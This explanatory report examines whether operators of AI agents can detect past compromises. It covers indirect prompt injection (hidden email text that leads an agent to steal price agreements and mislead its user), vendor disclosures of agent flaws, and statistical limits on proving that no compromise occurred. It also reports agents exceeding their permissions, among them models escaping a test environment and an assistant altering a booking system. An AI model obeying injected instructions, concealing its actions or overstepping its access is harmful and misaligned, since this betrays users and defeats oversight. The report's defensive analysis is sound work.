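# Can operators of AI agents know whether a compromise has already happened?

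## What counts as a compromised agent, and what its operator can see

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. It consists of an AI model, usually a large language model, and ordinary code that lets the model use tools such as a browser, a command line, an email account or a database. The term has no settled definition, but Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. An agent that goes wrong can send emails, change records or delete files, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

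Like all software, agents have security flaws, including some that are specific to agents. When a flaw becomes known, the company responsible often says that nobody exploited it. Whether the company can know this depends on what an exploited agent does, which traces it leaves, and who holds those traces.

An agent usually involves two companies, an operator and a provider. The operator, also called the deployer, runs the agent for its own staff or customers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the operator as the organisation that selects the model and tools, sets the policies, issues the credentials and takes responsibility for the agent's operation. The provider supplies the model, or the whole agent as a hosted product, and holds the records on its own servers. One company can be both, as when an AI developer runs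 its own agents in-house.

### One run, step by step

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. For example, when an employee of a furniture maker asks an assistant to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates, the run has three steps.

1. The agent's software sends the model the employee's request, the operator's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a structured request to open the supplier's email. The software carries out the request and adds the text of the email to the model's input.
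2. The model outputs a search of the company's file store. The software runs the search, and the delivery schedule joins the input.
3. The model writes a reply and a request to send it. The software sends the reply from the employee's account, and the model tells the employee that the supplier has an answer.

Surapani and colleagues call each such request a tool invocation. They want security checks at this point because it is where the model's text turns into an action on something outside the model. A transcript is the full record of the run: instructions, model output, tool calls and tool results. An audit log lists only which account did what to which object and when.

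Now suppose the supplier's email also contains a paragraph, in white text on a white background, with instructions to find the company's price agreements and send them to a second address. The software adds this paragraph to the model's input with the rest of the email, and the model may act on it. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, an agent reads content with hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats this as a problem of authority, because the agent is acting for a user who has set a legitimate task, and the outside source has no right to direct it. The attacker doesn't have to be in contact with the agent during the run, since the text can sit in an inbox until an ordinary task leads the agent to it. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and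 Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "agent hijacking" for injections that cause harmful actions.

The weakness arises because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whereas programmers can make a database keep the two apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may therefore never eliminate the weakness completely, as they could with the comparable attack on databases. Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates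 ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

The furniture maker's hijacked run differs from the normal one by only one search and one message. The agent opens the file store with its usual credential, reads a file the employee is entitled to read, and sends mail with the mail tool the operator gave it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that clicks and types in the user's browser "just as you would". A website's records therefore show a logged-in customer whether the agent was following the user's instructions or an attacker's.

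Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program uses its privileges for someone who has none. By authenticating the agent, the file store can establish which account is calling. As Surapani and colleagues point out, that does not establish that the action serves the person or task the agent is supposed to be working for. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a more serious case. An attacker takes over a minor tool attached to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

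The employee is no better placed, since most users look only at the final reply. Dziemian and colleagues designed their competition around this, and in 34 of its 41 scenarios an attack counted only if the reply also passed a check for signs of the attack. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and hidden text in a fake marketing message leads the agent to mark a critical deadline notice as read and give the user a plausible summary that omits it.

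A compromise is any event in which someone without authority over an agent, or over the system it runs on, makes the agent act for them. An attacker can do this through injection, or by stealing the agent's access key, tampering with a tool, or planting a false entry in the memory that some agents carry between runs. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on such an entry long after its original source has disappeared. The run in which the damage happens may then contain the false entry but nothing about where it came from.

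### Flaws, exploitation and unauthorised actions

Public statements about agent security do not clearly distinguish between someone finding a flaw, someone exploiting one, and an agent exceeding its limits with no attacker involved.

Researchers usually show that a flaw exists by successfully attacking a target of their own. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. In an OpenAI demonstration that CyberScoop describes, a planted email led an agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss (both hypothetical) when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

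Success rates from such tests don't measure how often attacks occur. The competitors in the contest could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on the success of one-turn attacks. A single attempt can also understate the risk, because model output varies between runs. When CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each on an agent built on a 2024 model, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. So an operator that feeds a suspicious email to its agent again and sees the agent ignore it has learned little about what the agent did the first time.

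Exploitation is the use of a flaw against a real target. Public evidence of it is scarcer, but some exists. According to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, as a measure against abuse, and said in December 2026 that it would stop. Only someone with a particular agent's records could determine whether that agent complied. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents, which is evidence of intent and preparation more than of completed attacks.

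An unauthorised action is one where the agent oversteps on its own, with no outsider directing it. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate relayed an ABC News report that an assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and had taken another customer off a waiting list. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a German wiki over three months. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during security tests. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), also cites OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

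The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 are unauthorised actions by agents, not hijackings. They are good evidence of how readily a company can notice and reconstruct what its agents did, but they can't be used to estimate how often attackers hijack agents. They may also make hijackings look easier to detect than they are. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents, whereas a competent attacker includes instructions in the injection to hide what the agent does.

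Operators also need records to tell a hijacking from an unauthorised action. An agent might send a stranger the price agreements because of an injection or because it misread its task, and the message would be identical in both cases. The cases differ in what the model read before sending it.

### Who holds which record

The furniture maker's run leaves traces in five places.

| Holder | What it can see | What it cannot see |
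|---|---|---|
| User's device | The request, the final reply, the permissions the employee granted, the sent-mail folder | The model's full input; the steps in between, unless the product displays them |
| Operator | Its standing instructions, the agent's credentials and permissions, and any transcripts or logs it keeps | Records on the provider's servers, unless the provider shares them; the inner workings of outside tools |
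| Agent provider | The model's input and output, including its reasoning, for as long as the provider keeps them | What happened after a message or file left the agent; often, whether the employee wanted the action |
| File store and mail service | Each access or message, with account, object and time | The employee's request; the text that prompted the access |
| System at the far end | The message that arrived and its attachments | Everything that happened before it arrived |

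In a hijacking, the system at the far end may belong to the attacker, who has no reason to share its records.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that an investigator would need logs of all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, documentation of the system and its changes, and details of the tools. In the example, the decisive evidence is the employee's message and the email as the model received it. Comparing them shows that the request for the price agreements came from the email and not from the employee. The operator and the provider are the most likely to have both, and only if they kept them. The file store's records show only two permitted reads by one familiar account, a few seconds apart.

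Some compromises show up only when someone compares records kept by two different parties. If a thief uses the agent's stolen key from another machine, the file store's log shows a normal-looking access under the agent's name, but the operator's transcripts show no matching run. The employee's mailbox is even weaker evidence, because the agent can edit it. One of CAISI's test attacks has the agent email the user's five largest files to a stranger, then delete the originals and the sent message.

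There are also gaps in what an operator can see, and diligence may not close them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the material that users give a model, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the boundary an operator monitors, and that fragmented logs can obscure how agents sharing a task reached a decision. Providers' records also expire, and some are never kept. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. David C advises system designers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. An operator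 without such logs depends on whatever records its provider still has.

People outside these organisations see far less. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a malicious email could extract confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues observe that they omit the logs, reasoning traces and change history an outsider would need to work out why the assistant complied and whether the fix was adequate.

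### From "not aware" to "an outsider checked"

A company that denies exploitation may be making any of four claims, which can be ranked by how much a listener could check. A company that makes the least checkable claim may still be right.

"We are not aware of any exploitation" is the weakest statement. It describes only what the company knows, so a company that has never looked for exploitation can say it truthfully.

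"We found no evidence of exploitation" implies that the operator searched, but not how thoroughly. An operator could say this after one engineer spent an afternoon reading the file store's log, where the hijacked run looks ordinary, or after a team read every transcript since the product's launch.

An operator that finds no compromise can make a bounded claim by stating which systems, records and dates it searched, and how. Readers can then see what the search did not cover. Anthropic reported something close to this in September 2026, though about unauthorised actions rather than compromise. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. An earlier, smaller scan had missed a set of relevant transcripts, and because Anthropic had described that scan, it could also explain where it had fallen short.

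"An outsider checked" is the strongest answer, because it no longer comes only from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. That investigation has not yet produced findings, and an outside reviewer can't read records that nobody kept. If only the file store's log survives from the furniture maker's run, an independent expert will find the same two permitted reads by a familiar account that the company found.

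## What companies say after a flaw is found, and how such statements have held up

After a flaw in an agent product becomes public, most companies make the weakest of these claims or don't address exploitation at all. In three of seven cases made public between June 2025 and June 2026, the company denied exploitation or said it knew of none, and cited no records. In three more, the companies' published responses didn't mention exploitation. Only Amazon Web Services gave a reason that an outsider could check, and that reason came from reading the attacker's code, not from searching logs.

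### Denials that cite no records

Microsoft gave one of the firmest responses after the discovery of EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that an attacker could exploit by sending an email, even if the user never opened it. A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim Security, the start-up that found the flaw, for reporting it "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has "No" in its field for exploitation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Aim cofounder Adir Gruss said only that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers. As an outsider he could hardly have said more, because the relevant records were on Microsoft's servers and in its customers' mailboxes.

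The denial has to cover a long period. Gruss told Goldman that Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, and that the whole process took five months. The flaw had also existed for an unknown period before January, during which nobody at Microsoft had reason to look for this attack. Customers were unlikely to report the attack, since it made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from. At the time, Copilot's audit log could also omit files the assistant had read.

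A year later, in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft again answered "No" on whether another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, had been exploited. The security firm Varonis had found that a single click on a genuine microsoft.com link could let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and indexed files, The Next Web reported. Microsoft adds that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that customers need do nothing, and that it is publishing the entry for transparency. Microsoft doesn't specify a period, any records or a method of search. Readers can't tell whether anyone searched, so they have no grounds for giving this "No" more weight than "we are not aware".

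A flaw in ServiceNow's software for running company help desks and workflows let people without a login impersonate legitimate users and act in their name. It affected the company's AI agents, among other components. The security firm AppOmni found the flaw in October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, and it told the public in January 2026. CyberScoop reported that the company had no evidence of exploitation before the fix. According to Red Hot Cyber's version of ServiceNow's advisory, the company was not aware of any exploitation against customers' systems. ServiceNow may well have said both, but only the first wording implies that someone searched, so readers of the two reports could come away with different ideas of what the company had done.

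### Responses that leave exploitation out

ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search a user's inbox and write reports on it. An attacker could obtain private data from the inbox by sending one email. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the security firm Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. OpenAI had launched Deep Research in February, so the exposure lasted about six months at most. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed the report, described the company's work on safeguards and welcomed outside research, but did not tell The Record whether anyone had used the flaw. Radware said it had not seen any exploitation.

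Radware, which gave the reassurance, was poorly placed to detect such a theft. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data out from there, so the theft left "no network level evidence" and, as Radware pointed out, a business customer had almost no chance of detecting it. A customer who knew what to look for could have searched its mailboxes for the planted email, but only OpenAI had the records to establish whether the agent had obeyed it.

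Salesforce also said nothing about exploitation when it responded to ForcedLeak, a flaw that let an outsider make its Agentforce agents send out a company's customer data. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates the fixes to 8 September 2025 and the public disclosure to 25 September. Salesforce's spokesperson said the company was aware of the flaw and had released patches, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

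Here, though, customers could investigate for themselves. The attacker's text arrived as a sales lead, meaning an enquiry from a possible buyer, and stayed in the customer's own database. The Hacker News (2025) relayed advice to search existing leads for unusual instructions. Part of the fix was to recover an expired web domain that Salesforce's software still trusted. The domain's registration history, which neither Salesforce nor its customers controlled, would show whether anyone else had held it in the meantime.

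Reports in April 2026 described an attack called "Comment and Control," in which text that an outsider posted to a software project could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub reveal secret access keys. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University had discovered it. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings, and that Anthropic paid a reward of $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. Anthropic had received its report in October 2025 and rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. None of the three had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to flag a known flaw. Guan told Lyons (2026),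 in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that he knew some users were still on vulnerable versions.

The stolen keys would have appeared in the affected project's own comments and job logs, so project owners had the evidence, but no company had publicly told them to look for it. GitHub keeps job logs for 90 days by default, so a project attacked in the autumn of 2025 had probably lost them by April. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective wording to its agent's instructions and that Anthropic had blocked one tool, but that the underlying weakness remained in both products. If the fixes were only partial, it is hard to say when the exposure ended, and a company can't claim that nobody exploited the flaw "before the fix".

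None of this is evidence that anyone exploited these flaws. The Next Web writes that attackers are already exploiting vulnerabilities of this kind, but it describes no such attack on any of the three tools.

### A denial based on the attacker's code

In July 2025 an intruder tampered with Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reported that the added code contained instructions for the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. The first version of AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), dated 23 July, said that someone had attempted an unapproved change and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later AWS revised the bulletin to say that the intruder had used an access token with excessive permissions to get the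 code into the product, and that AWS had then distributed it to users in version 1.84.0. According to the revision, the code failed to run because of a syntax error.

The revision altered AWS's account of what had happened but not its conclusion that no customer was harmed. The attempted change had succeeded and reached customers' machines. This was exploitation as defined above, although it failed at the last step. BeyondMachines quotes AWS as saying it had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted", which is compatible with all of this. Microsoft also used the word "impact" in its statement on EchoLeak, and a company can deny impact without denying that an attack took place.

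Still, AWS gave better evidence than Microsoft did. It published a hash of the altered version, a kind of digital fingerprint, so anyone with a copy could confirm that it was the right file and then check whether the malicious code could run. They could do this without logs and without trusting AWS. But the check covers only this code. To establish whether the intruder used the token for anything else, AWS would have needed access records, and its bulletin cites none.

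The following compares the evidence each company cited with the places where use of the flaw would have left traces, judging by how the flaw worked.

| Case | Where traces of use would lie | Evidence the company cited |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | The email in the customer's mailbox; Copilot's input and outgoing requests at Microsoft | None |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft) | Records of clicked links at the customer; Copilot's searches and outgoing requests at Microsoft | None |
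| ServiceNow agents | Logins and actions under impersonated accounts, at ServiceNow or at customers who host the software themselves | None reported |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | The email in the user's mailbox; the agent's transcript and web requests at OpenAI | No statement on exploitation |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | Leads in the customer's database; the agent's outgoing requests at Salesforce; the domain's registration history | No statement on exploitation |
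| Comment and Control (Anthropic, Google, GitHub) | Comments and job logs in each project on GitHub; use of the stolen keys elsewhere | No statement on exploitation |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | The altered file; records of the token's use | The altered file |

In some cases the vendor can't search the most important records. ServiceNow, for example, doesn't run the systems of customers who host its software themselves. A later flaw in Amazon Q Developer could let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer once the developer had opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it. According to SC Media, AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May. AWS published *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) on 23 June. The first traces of such an attack would be on the developer's machine. AWS might see signs of it later if the attacker used stolen keys to enter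 the developer's cloud account.

### Salesloft Drift, a theft that customers could trace

Drift, a chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, talks to potential customers on businesses' websites. It held access tokens for many of those businesses' Salesforce databases. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers who had obtained the tokens used them to export data from hundreds of organisations. Many of the victims could work out what they had lost. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025) record that Salesforce cut Drift's connection to its platform, and that the incident "did not stem from a vulnerability within the core Salesforce platform".

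Google's threat intelligence team published an account of the thefts on 26 August. The attackers had deleted the export jobs they created, but they could not delete Salesforce's event logs, and Google told affected organisations to search those logs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reconstructed the intrusion into its Salesforce account step by step and determined that the attackers had taken the text of its customer support cases. It searched that text for secrets, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all.

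Cloudflare could trace the theft because the attackers used the Drift chat agent's stolen keys from their own machines rather than hijacking its reasoning. Their bulk exports looked unlike Drift's ordinary traffic, and they didn't control the platform's logs. In an attack like EchoLeak, the agent itself reads the data, so equally good logs would show only ordinary access. The Drift case is therefore good evidence that customers can trace stolen agent credentials, but it offers little evidence that they could trace an injection.

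Salesloft initially said that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, which proved too narrow. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as compromised.

### Statements that companies later corrected

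Companies outside AI have a longer history of such corrections. Okta, whose products handle logins for other companies, disclosed in October 2023 that an intruder had viewed files in its customer support system. On 3 November it said 134 customers were affected, fewer than 1% of the total. At the end of the month it announced that the intruder had also downloaded a list of the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system.

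A company can search its logs, say in good faith that it found nothing, and be wrong. Okta had the relevant logs throughout, but its investigators spent two weeks searching for records of someone opening support cases. The intruder had gone straight to a list of files, which produced a different type of log entry. Investigators found those entries after BeyondTrust, a customer that had spotted an attack on its own systems, gave Okta a suspicious network address. They then reran a report the intruder had run to see what was in it, but they did so with filters on, and only later noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs.

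In July 2020 Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, schools and hospitals, told customers that a ransomware attacker had not obtained bank account details or social security numbers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, Blackbaud's technical and customer staff learned within days that this was false but didn't tell the executives responsible for public disclosures, and the company had no procedure to make sure that they did. Its quarterly report in August described such a theft as a hypothetical risk. Blackbaud corrected the record at the end of September. In 2023 it paid $3 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought its own case, treating the inaccurate notice to customers as a separate unfair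 practice.

In October 2024 the SEC settled with four more companies, this time over statements they made after attackers broke in through a back door hidden in 2020 updates to SolarWinds network software. Avaya told investors that the intruder had accessed a limited number of emails, although it knew the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Unisys described intrusions as a hypothetical risk although it knew of two in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. Unisys paid $4 million, and Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast paid about $1 million each. None admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

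Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented from the settlements and accused the majority of second-guessing companies in hindsight. Three months earlier, a federal judge had dismissed the SEC's claim that SolarWinds itself had misled investors in its first report of the attack, also on the ground that it relied on hindsight.

The SEC's complaints against Blackbaud, Avaya and Unisys were about companies that disclosed less than they knew, so better logs would not have helped. Okta's error matters most for agents because the people investigating searched in good faith and still missed evidence they already had.

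These cases can't show how often such denials are wrong. True denials never need correcting, so they are missing from these cases. Many false denials are missing too, because correcting one requires new evidence, and there is none to find when no records survive. Okta, for example, could correct its count only because it had kept the logs.

### Who has to prove what

If the records can't settle whether a compromise happened, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. US health privacy rules place it on the organisation that held the data. Under the breach notification rule that belongs to HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, any use or disclosure of unsecured patient data that the rules don't permit counts as a breach, unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that the data was compromised. Its assessment must cover at least four factors:

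- the kind of data, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it
- who used the data or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk since

Under most other rules, the duty to report depends on what the company has found. California requires notice when an unauthorised person has acquired personal data, or when the company reasonably believes so. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell the regulator, and European regulators take "aware" to mean reasonably certain. Listed companies in the US must report an incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material.

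The difference matters most for an operator with poor records. Suppose a clinic finds that its agent sent a patient's file to an unknown address, and it has no log showing whether anyone opened the file. Under HIPAA the clinic has to notify the patient, because it can't demonstrate a low probability that the file was compromised. Now suppose a retailer in California hears of a flaw in its agent and has kept no transcripts. It has no grounds to believe that anyone took data, so it has nothing to report. If it had kept careful transcripts, it might have found a theft and had to disclose it. The GDPR somewhat reduces this advantage of keeping poor records, because it also requires companies to secure personal data properly.

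HIPAA's presumption that a breach occurred applies only once patient data has gone somewhere it shouldn't have. It does not yet apply to a hospital that learns its assistant had a flaw like EchoLeak but has no sign that anyone used it.

Companies have good reasons to say "no evidence" in that period. Investigators can report what they found, but they can't prove that nothing happened. A flat denial that later proves false can lead to the kind of action Blackbaud faced. Customers also need to hear about a flaw quickly, often before anyone could have finished a thorough review. And a company that describes its logs in detail may show attackers what it can't detect.

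Critics object that readers take "no evidence" to mean "no", and the agent cases give them some support. Goldman reported that, according to Microsoft, EchoLeak had not affected customers, and exploitDog repeats Microsoft's "No" without indicating how Microsoft reached it. The phrase can also do practical harm, because a customer who takes it for a "no" has little reason to search its own mailboxes, sales leads or project logs, which held part of the evidence in several of these cases.

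The critics are right about the effect of these statements, though the companies have a point about the wording, and a company could satisfy both by stating the limits of its claim. ServiceNow, for instance, could have kept its cautious phrase and added which hosted systems it had checked, for which dates and in which logs, and that it could not see the systems its customers run themselves.

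## What a search that finds nothing can prove

A search that finds no compromise can be strong evidence that none happened, or nearly worthless, depending on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Medical trials have the same problem. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although by their own calculation they needed 1,800. That left them a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. They detected none and concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

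When someone reports "no evidence", Altman and Bland advise asking first whether there is any information at all. An operator that has deleted its transcripts has none, so its empty search shouldn't change anyone's mind. But the title of their article, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, is too strong as a general rule. If a search would very probably have turned up a compromise, finding nothing is evidence that there wasn't one. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls this the Probabilistic View and objects that it doesn't fit the sciences of the deep past, where researchers draw on missing evidence even though they would seldom expect to find any. In Brewer's alternative, missing evidence is useful because it prompts researchers to investigate related assumptions. An operator can use both ideas by calculating how strongly an empty search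 counts against a compromise and checking whether its logging was working.

### How far an empty search lowers the probability

Suppose an operator learns that its agent had a flaw for some months, and suppose the agent was compromised at most once in that time. Whether a search would find a compromise depends on three quantities.

- *t* is the chance that the compromise falls within the period for which the operator still has records.
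- *c* is coverage, the share of relevant activity in that period that the operator recorded and then searched.
- *d* is sensitivity, the probability that the review recognises a compromised run when that run's record is in front of it.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking much the same questions about drug studies that report no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

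The search succeeds only if all three go right, so it finds the compromise with probability *c* × *t* × *d*, or *ctd* for short. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the compromise happened. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *ctd*) / (1 − *p* · *ctd*)

The numerator is the probability that a compromise happened and the search missed it. The denominator is the probability that the search finds nothing, whether or not a compromise happened, assuming that staff check every alert and correctly dismiss the false ones.

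Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 operators in the same position have had a compromise, so *p* is 10%. Each of the 1,000 has searched 80% of the relevant activity, has a 70% chance of still holding records from the right period, and recognises 60% of compromised runs. Then *ctd* is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.336, so about 34 of the 100 find their compromise. The other 66 find nothing, and so do the 900 that never had one. Of the 966 operators that found nothing, 66 have had a compromise, so finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to about 6.9%.

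With *c* = 0.98, *t* = 1 and *d* = 0.95, a search finds 93% of compromises, and an empty result lowers the probability of a compromise from 10% to about 0.8%. An operator in either situation could truthfully say "we found no evidence of exploitation".

Because the factors multiply, *ctd* can't be higher than the lowest one. Suppose an operator keeps transcripts for 30 days and learns of a flaw that was open for six months. If the attack was equally likely on any of those days, *t* is about one sixth. Even a perfect review of every surviving transcript then lowers a 10% probability of compromise only to about 8.5%. To lower it further, the operator would have needed to keep transcripts longer, because a better detector can't recover deleted ones.

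The factors can also differ between parts of a system. Animal-health researchers, who often have to judge whether a country is free of a disease, account for this with scenario trees, which split a population into groups with different chances of infection (*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). A provider could do the same for its customers. If 70% of the risk lies in systems it hosts, where its search finds 90% of compromises, and 30% lies in systems that customers run and it can't see, the whole search finds only 63% of compromises.

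A failed search is still useful to someone who knows how likely it was to find the target if the target was there. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and three phases of underwater searching failed to find the wreck. The first phase listened for the aircraft's locator beacons, and hearing nothing in an area was evidence that the wreck was elsewhere only if the beacons were working. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) report in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that the French accident investigators asked for a probability distribution that took the earlier searches into account. Searchers used the resulting maps in 2011 and found the wreck after a week, in a high-probability area, according to *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*. Because they knew there was a wreck, each empty patch of seabed made the other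 patches more likely, and finding the wreck settled where it was. An operator who searches for a compromise and finds nothing may never learn whether there was one.

### What a random sample can rule out

Reading every transcript takes a lot of work, so an operator may read a random sample instead. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons reading reports of no complications to remember a simple statistical rule for samples that turn up nothing. If an event hasn't occurred in any of *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

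The rule follows from the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs are all clean. If a fraction *r* of all runs is compromised, that chance is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. It is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *r* is higher.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, repeat a well-known example. The contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one, so the clean record alone can't show that the new agent is safer.

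The rule assumes that the observer recognises the event whenever it happens. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, wrote that most animal-disease surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and that these assumptions are "virtually always invalid". If a review detects only a fraction *d* of compromised runs, the upper limit rises to 3/(*nd*). For example, if an operator samples 10,000 runs, uses a review that detects 60% of compromised runs and finds nothing, the upper limit is 3/6,000, or 0.05%, which is about 500 compromised runs per million.

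A sample can do even less about a targeted attack. The rule puts an upper limit on how common something could be, but an attacker who wants one company's price agreements may need only a single run. If an operator samples 10,000 of a million runs, that run has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and the review has a 0.6% chance of both seeing and recognising it. Finding nothing then lowers a 10% probability of such an attack to 9.95%. An operator has to search nearly everything to rule out a single event. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. Hearing from 99% of a city's residents that they had no burglaries is much better evidence that there were none than hearing it from 10%.

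Vets have the same difficulty with a herd that may contain one sick animal. Stevenson and Sergeant's guide to disease survey software, *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR*, gives an example in which surveyors test 30 animals from each herd of 80 to 100. If 1% of the animals are infected and the test has a sensitivity of 95%, the chance of detecting the disease in any one herd is only 28% to 36%. When a disease is concentrated in a few herds, surveyors sample herds first and then animals within them. In one of the guide's examples, this takes 656 herds and at least 66 animals from each, or about 43,000 animals. A provider with thousands of customers is in a similar position, because an attacker may have targeted only one of them.

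Surveyors can also look where disease is most likely, which Stevenson and Sergeant call risk-based sampling. The furniture maker could read every run in which its agent opened an external email and then sent something to an unfamiliar address. That would catch the theft of the price agreements with far less reading than a random sample would require, but it would miss an attack that only changed a delivery date.

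### Why most alerts are false

An operator that wants to search every run needs an automatic detector, but when attacks are rare, most of the detector's alerts can be false. Suppose that five runs in a million are compromised, and that the detector recognises 60% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For every million runs, it produces three true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes an alert, one person would need about five months of full-time work to check them all.

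*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that when intrusions are rare, a program that watches computer logs for them can raise mostly false alarms even if it seldom mistakes normal activity for an intrusion. In its example, a small network produces a million log entries a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught both but raised a false alarm on 0.1% of the other events would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that people would then stop caring about the alarms.

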